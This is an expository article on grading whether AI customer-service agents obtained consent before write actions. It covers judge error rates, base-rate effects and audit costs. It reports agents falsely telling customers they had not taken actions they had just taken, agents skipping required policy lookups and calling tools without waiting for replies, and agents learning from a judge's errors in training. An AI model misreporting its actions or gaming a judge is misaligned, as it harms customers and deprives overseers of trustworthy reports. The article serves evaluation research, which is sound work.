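Before testing whether a customer confirmed an action, a grader has to know that the action happened, and the agent's messages don't reliably show this. In Huyut's study, four language models worked as agents for a simulated bank in 3,120 short conversations, and a program scored their tool calls and messages. The agents broke a rule in 287 conversations. In 26.1% of those, both judges found that the agent had told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken.

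In a typical case, a customer asked to withdraw from a credit agreement after the 14-day limit, and the agent processed the withdrawal. When the customer then asked for an exception, the agent replied that the period had expired and it couldn't process the withdrawal. Someone who read only the messages would have recorded a correct refusal.

This was most common, at 41.3% of violations, when the model had to write its list of actions and its message in one reply. In several of these conversations, the model corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, but the list above it already included the withdrawal.

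The customer's second message was the same whatever the agent had done, and in these cases it was worded as if there had been a refusal. This wording may have prompted some of the denials, so denials could be less common in ordinary conversations.

Reassuring messages can be wrong too. Meyer and colleagues' simulated callers considered their goal met in 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of those calls failed verification. A caller could hear "your payment is recorded" but couldn't see whether the agent had recorded the right amount. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long documents, reports the same weakness in written summaries and calls the agent's self-report "the least reliable artifact in the trajectory".

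A grader should therefore start with the tool calls and their results, list every write action that succeeded, and then check earlier in the log for the proposal and the user's acceptance of each one. If the keyboard agent charged the gift card and then wrote "I haven't changed your order", the charge would still need a confirmation.

### Near misses in successful runs

An agent can also skip a required check and get the right result by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking date, and if the customer is telling the truth, the final database is correct.

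Rabinovich and colleagues find these cases using code that another program generated from the written policy. For each write action in the log, they run this code to see which facts the policy depends on, then search the earlier part of the log for a lookup that returned each fact. Any equivalent lookup is enough, since an agent could learn a flight's status from its status page or from a search for available flights. If there is no such lookup and the run still ended correctly, they count the run as a near miss.

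They tested six models on a corrected version of τ²-bench's airline tasks, with 200 runs per model. Between 8% and 17% of the runs that included a write action were near misses. Kang and colleagues, who developed POLICYGUIDE, instead counted individual write actions in successful runs. Without POLICYGUIDE, a required lookup was missing before 25.4% of the airline actions and 47.6% of the retail ones. With it, the figures were 15.6% and 34.7%.

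A program can find missing lookups accurately. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found every near miss in them with no false alarms. Code written by GPT-5.1 Codex also found every near miss, but only 41% of its flags were correct for one agent and 35% for the other. The false alarms occurred because the code missed lookups that were in the log. For the first agent, it reported a near-miss rate of 17% when the real rate was 7%.

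Missing consent is harder to detect than a missing lookup. A program can recognize a lookup by comparing its name and arguments with a list of acceptable ones, but acceptance has no fixed wording. Rabinovich and colleagues leave explicit confirmation out of their study, so a run with no near misses can still contain an unconfirmed action. When they tried using a language model to search the logs, they told it to ignore the customer's messages as unreliable. That makes sense for a booking date but would make a consent check impossible.

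Some faults in how an agent asks for confirmation are as easy to find as a missing lookup. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) counted 449 times in τ²-bench runs with perfect scores when a Claude agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, leaving the user no time to reply.

An operator can also write a rule that makes consent easier to check. In Huyut's simulated bank, the agent may not submit a loan application until the customer has stated its correct annual interest rate. A program can search for the number, and a customer who can state it has probably taken in the most important term. This requirement is reasonable for a loan, though it would be tiresome for someone buying a keyboard.

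### Clear replies from simulated customers

Most of these results come from simulated customers, who may be easier to understand than real ones. Simulated customers sometimes depart from their scripts, but they can do so and still answer "yes" clearly when asked. Meyer and colleagues discarded 305 of 4,200 calls because of such departures, which included skipping a request, volunteering a figure the caller should have asked for and hanging up too early.

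Meyer and colleagues also had some callers act angry. These callers were terse and impatient, which might produce replies like "Sure, whatever", but they had the same instructions as the calm callers on when to consent and when to refuse. In Yu and colleagues' audit, the judge and the checker had no disagreements about what a reply meant, which suggests that the simulated customers usually answered clearly. It's also possible that both misread the same replies.

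Benchmark tasks rarely make confirmation difficult on purpose. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) studied the airline tasks in τ³-bench, a later version of the same benchmark. The expected behaviour in a task's answer key typically gives only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation. They also found that in benchmarks generated by language models, the expected behaviour sometimes left out a required confirmation.

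Clear replies can make a judge look more accurate than it would be with real customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge is right about 99% of clear replies and 70% of unclear ones. If 2% of a benchmark's replies are unclear, its accuracy is

0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 70% ≈ 98.4%

If 20% of a real shop's replies are unclear, the same judge is right only 93.2% of the time.

Koren and colleagues test their judges by damaging tasks in known ways, such as swapping the expected behaviours of different tasks, and checking that the scores fall. A researcher could test judges of confirmation the same way, by taking logs that contain a clear yes and either replacing the yes with "How long will it take?" or changing the card in the tool call. A good judge should then change its verdict. For replies such as "I guess", several people should label the altered log first, because there may be no agreed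 answer to test the judge against.

### When most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 write actions are unconfirmed and a judge is right 95% of the time about both confirmed and unconfirmed actions, it will on average flag 19 unconfirmed actions and 49 confirmed ones.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
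| Unconfirmed | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Confirmed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 flagged actions (28%) are real violations. If 20% of the actions were unconfirmed instead of 2%, the same judge would flag 230, and 190 of those flags (83%) would be correct. The 2% figure is invented, but it is plausible for a capable agent because FORGE denied about one call for missing confirmation in every 50 retail conversations.

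Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge here. A program that passed every action without reading anything would be right 98% of the time and would find no violations. A judge that blocks valid actions can also score well on some tasks. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) used a language model to review each write action before it ran. Removing the conversation from the model's input raised the share of refusal tasks with the correct result from 95.8% to 99.0%. But the model then approved no write actions in 104 runs that needed one, because it could no longer see that the customer had agreed. A judge's accuracy on confirmed and unconfirmed actions should therefore be reported separately.

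If both error rates are known, one can estimate the real violation rate from the share of flagged actions. With the judge above, a real rate of *p* produces a flagged share of

f = 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p = (f − 0.05) / 0.90

A flagged share of 6.8% therefore means a real rate of 2%. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), an LLM judge flagged 9.7% of unguarded τ²-bench conversations for a call that broke the policy. For the three larger models, the share was between 5.1% and 7.6%. If that judge had the same 5% error rates per conversation, the real rate would be about 5% overall and between 0.1% and 3% for the larger models. The judge's actual error rates may be much lower, but the flagged share is hard to interpret without knowing them.

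A second judge can remove many false alarms. If two judges made independent errors and an action counted as a violation only when both flagged it, they would find 18 of the 20 real violations with two or three false alarms. But real judges often make the same errors. Huyut tried having the same model review each of an agent's actions, which cut the violation rate from 9.6% to 6.4%. The review made no difference to the credit withdrawal cases, where the agents were right 66.7% of the time with or without it, probably because the reviewer made the same mistake with the dates. Code that counts the days would help more than another reviewer in those cases, and a person would help more when an "ok" is doubtful.

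### The cost of each mistake

When a benchmark compares agents, false alarms make the differences between them look smaller. If one agent leaves 2% of its actions unconfirmed and another leaves 4%, the judge in the example will flag 6.8% and 8.6%. The second agent's true rate is twice the first's, but its flagged rate is only about a quarter higher. The ranking is still correct if the judge makes errors equally often for both agents. But an agent that lists three actions and asks for one yes could rank too low if the judge wrongly requires a separate yes for each action.

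In training, a judge's verdicts become rewards and penalties, so the agent may learn from the judge's mistakes. In the example, 49 of the 68 penalties would punish the agent for an action the customer had confirmed. The agent might respond by asking twice, or by pressing customers to type the exact word "yes". Misses can do more harm if they follow a pattern. A judge that always overlooks a swapped payment method would reward the agent every time it charged the wrong card. For training, it makes sense to penalise only clear violations and to have people regularly check for kinds of violation the judge misses.

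In an audit, a person can read each flagged log before anyone acts on it. At five minutes per action, checking 68 flagged actions takes less than six hours, while checking all 1,000 takes more than 83. A false alarm takes five minutes of the auditor's time, but a miss may leave a customer paying for something they never approved. An auditor might therefore prefer a judge that catches 99% of unconfirmed actions but correctly classifies only 90% of confirmed ones. It would flag about 118 actions, and the extra 50 would take roughly four more hours to read. That judge would be a bad choice if the shop automatically reversed every flagged action, because about 98 customers would lose a change they had agreed to.
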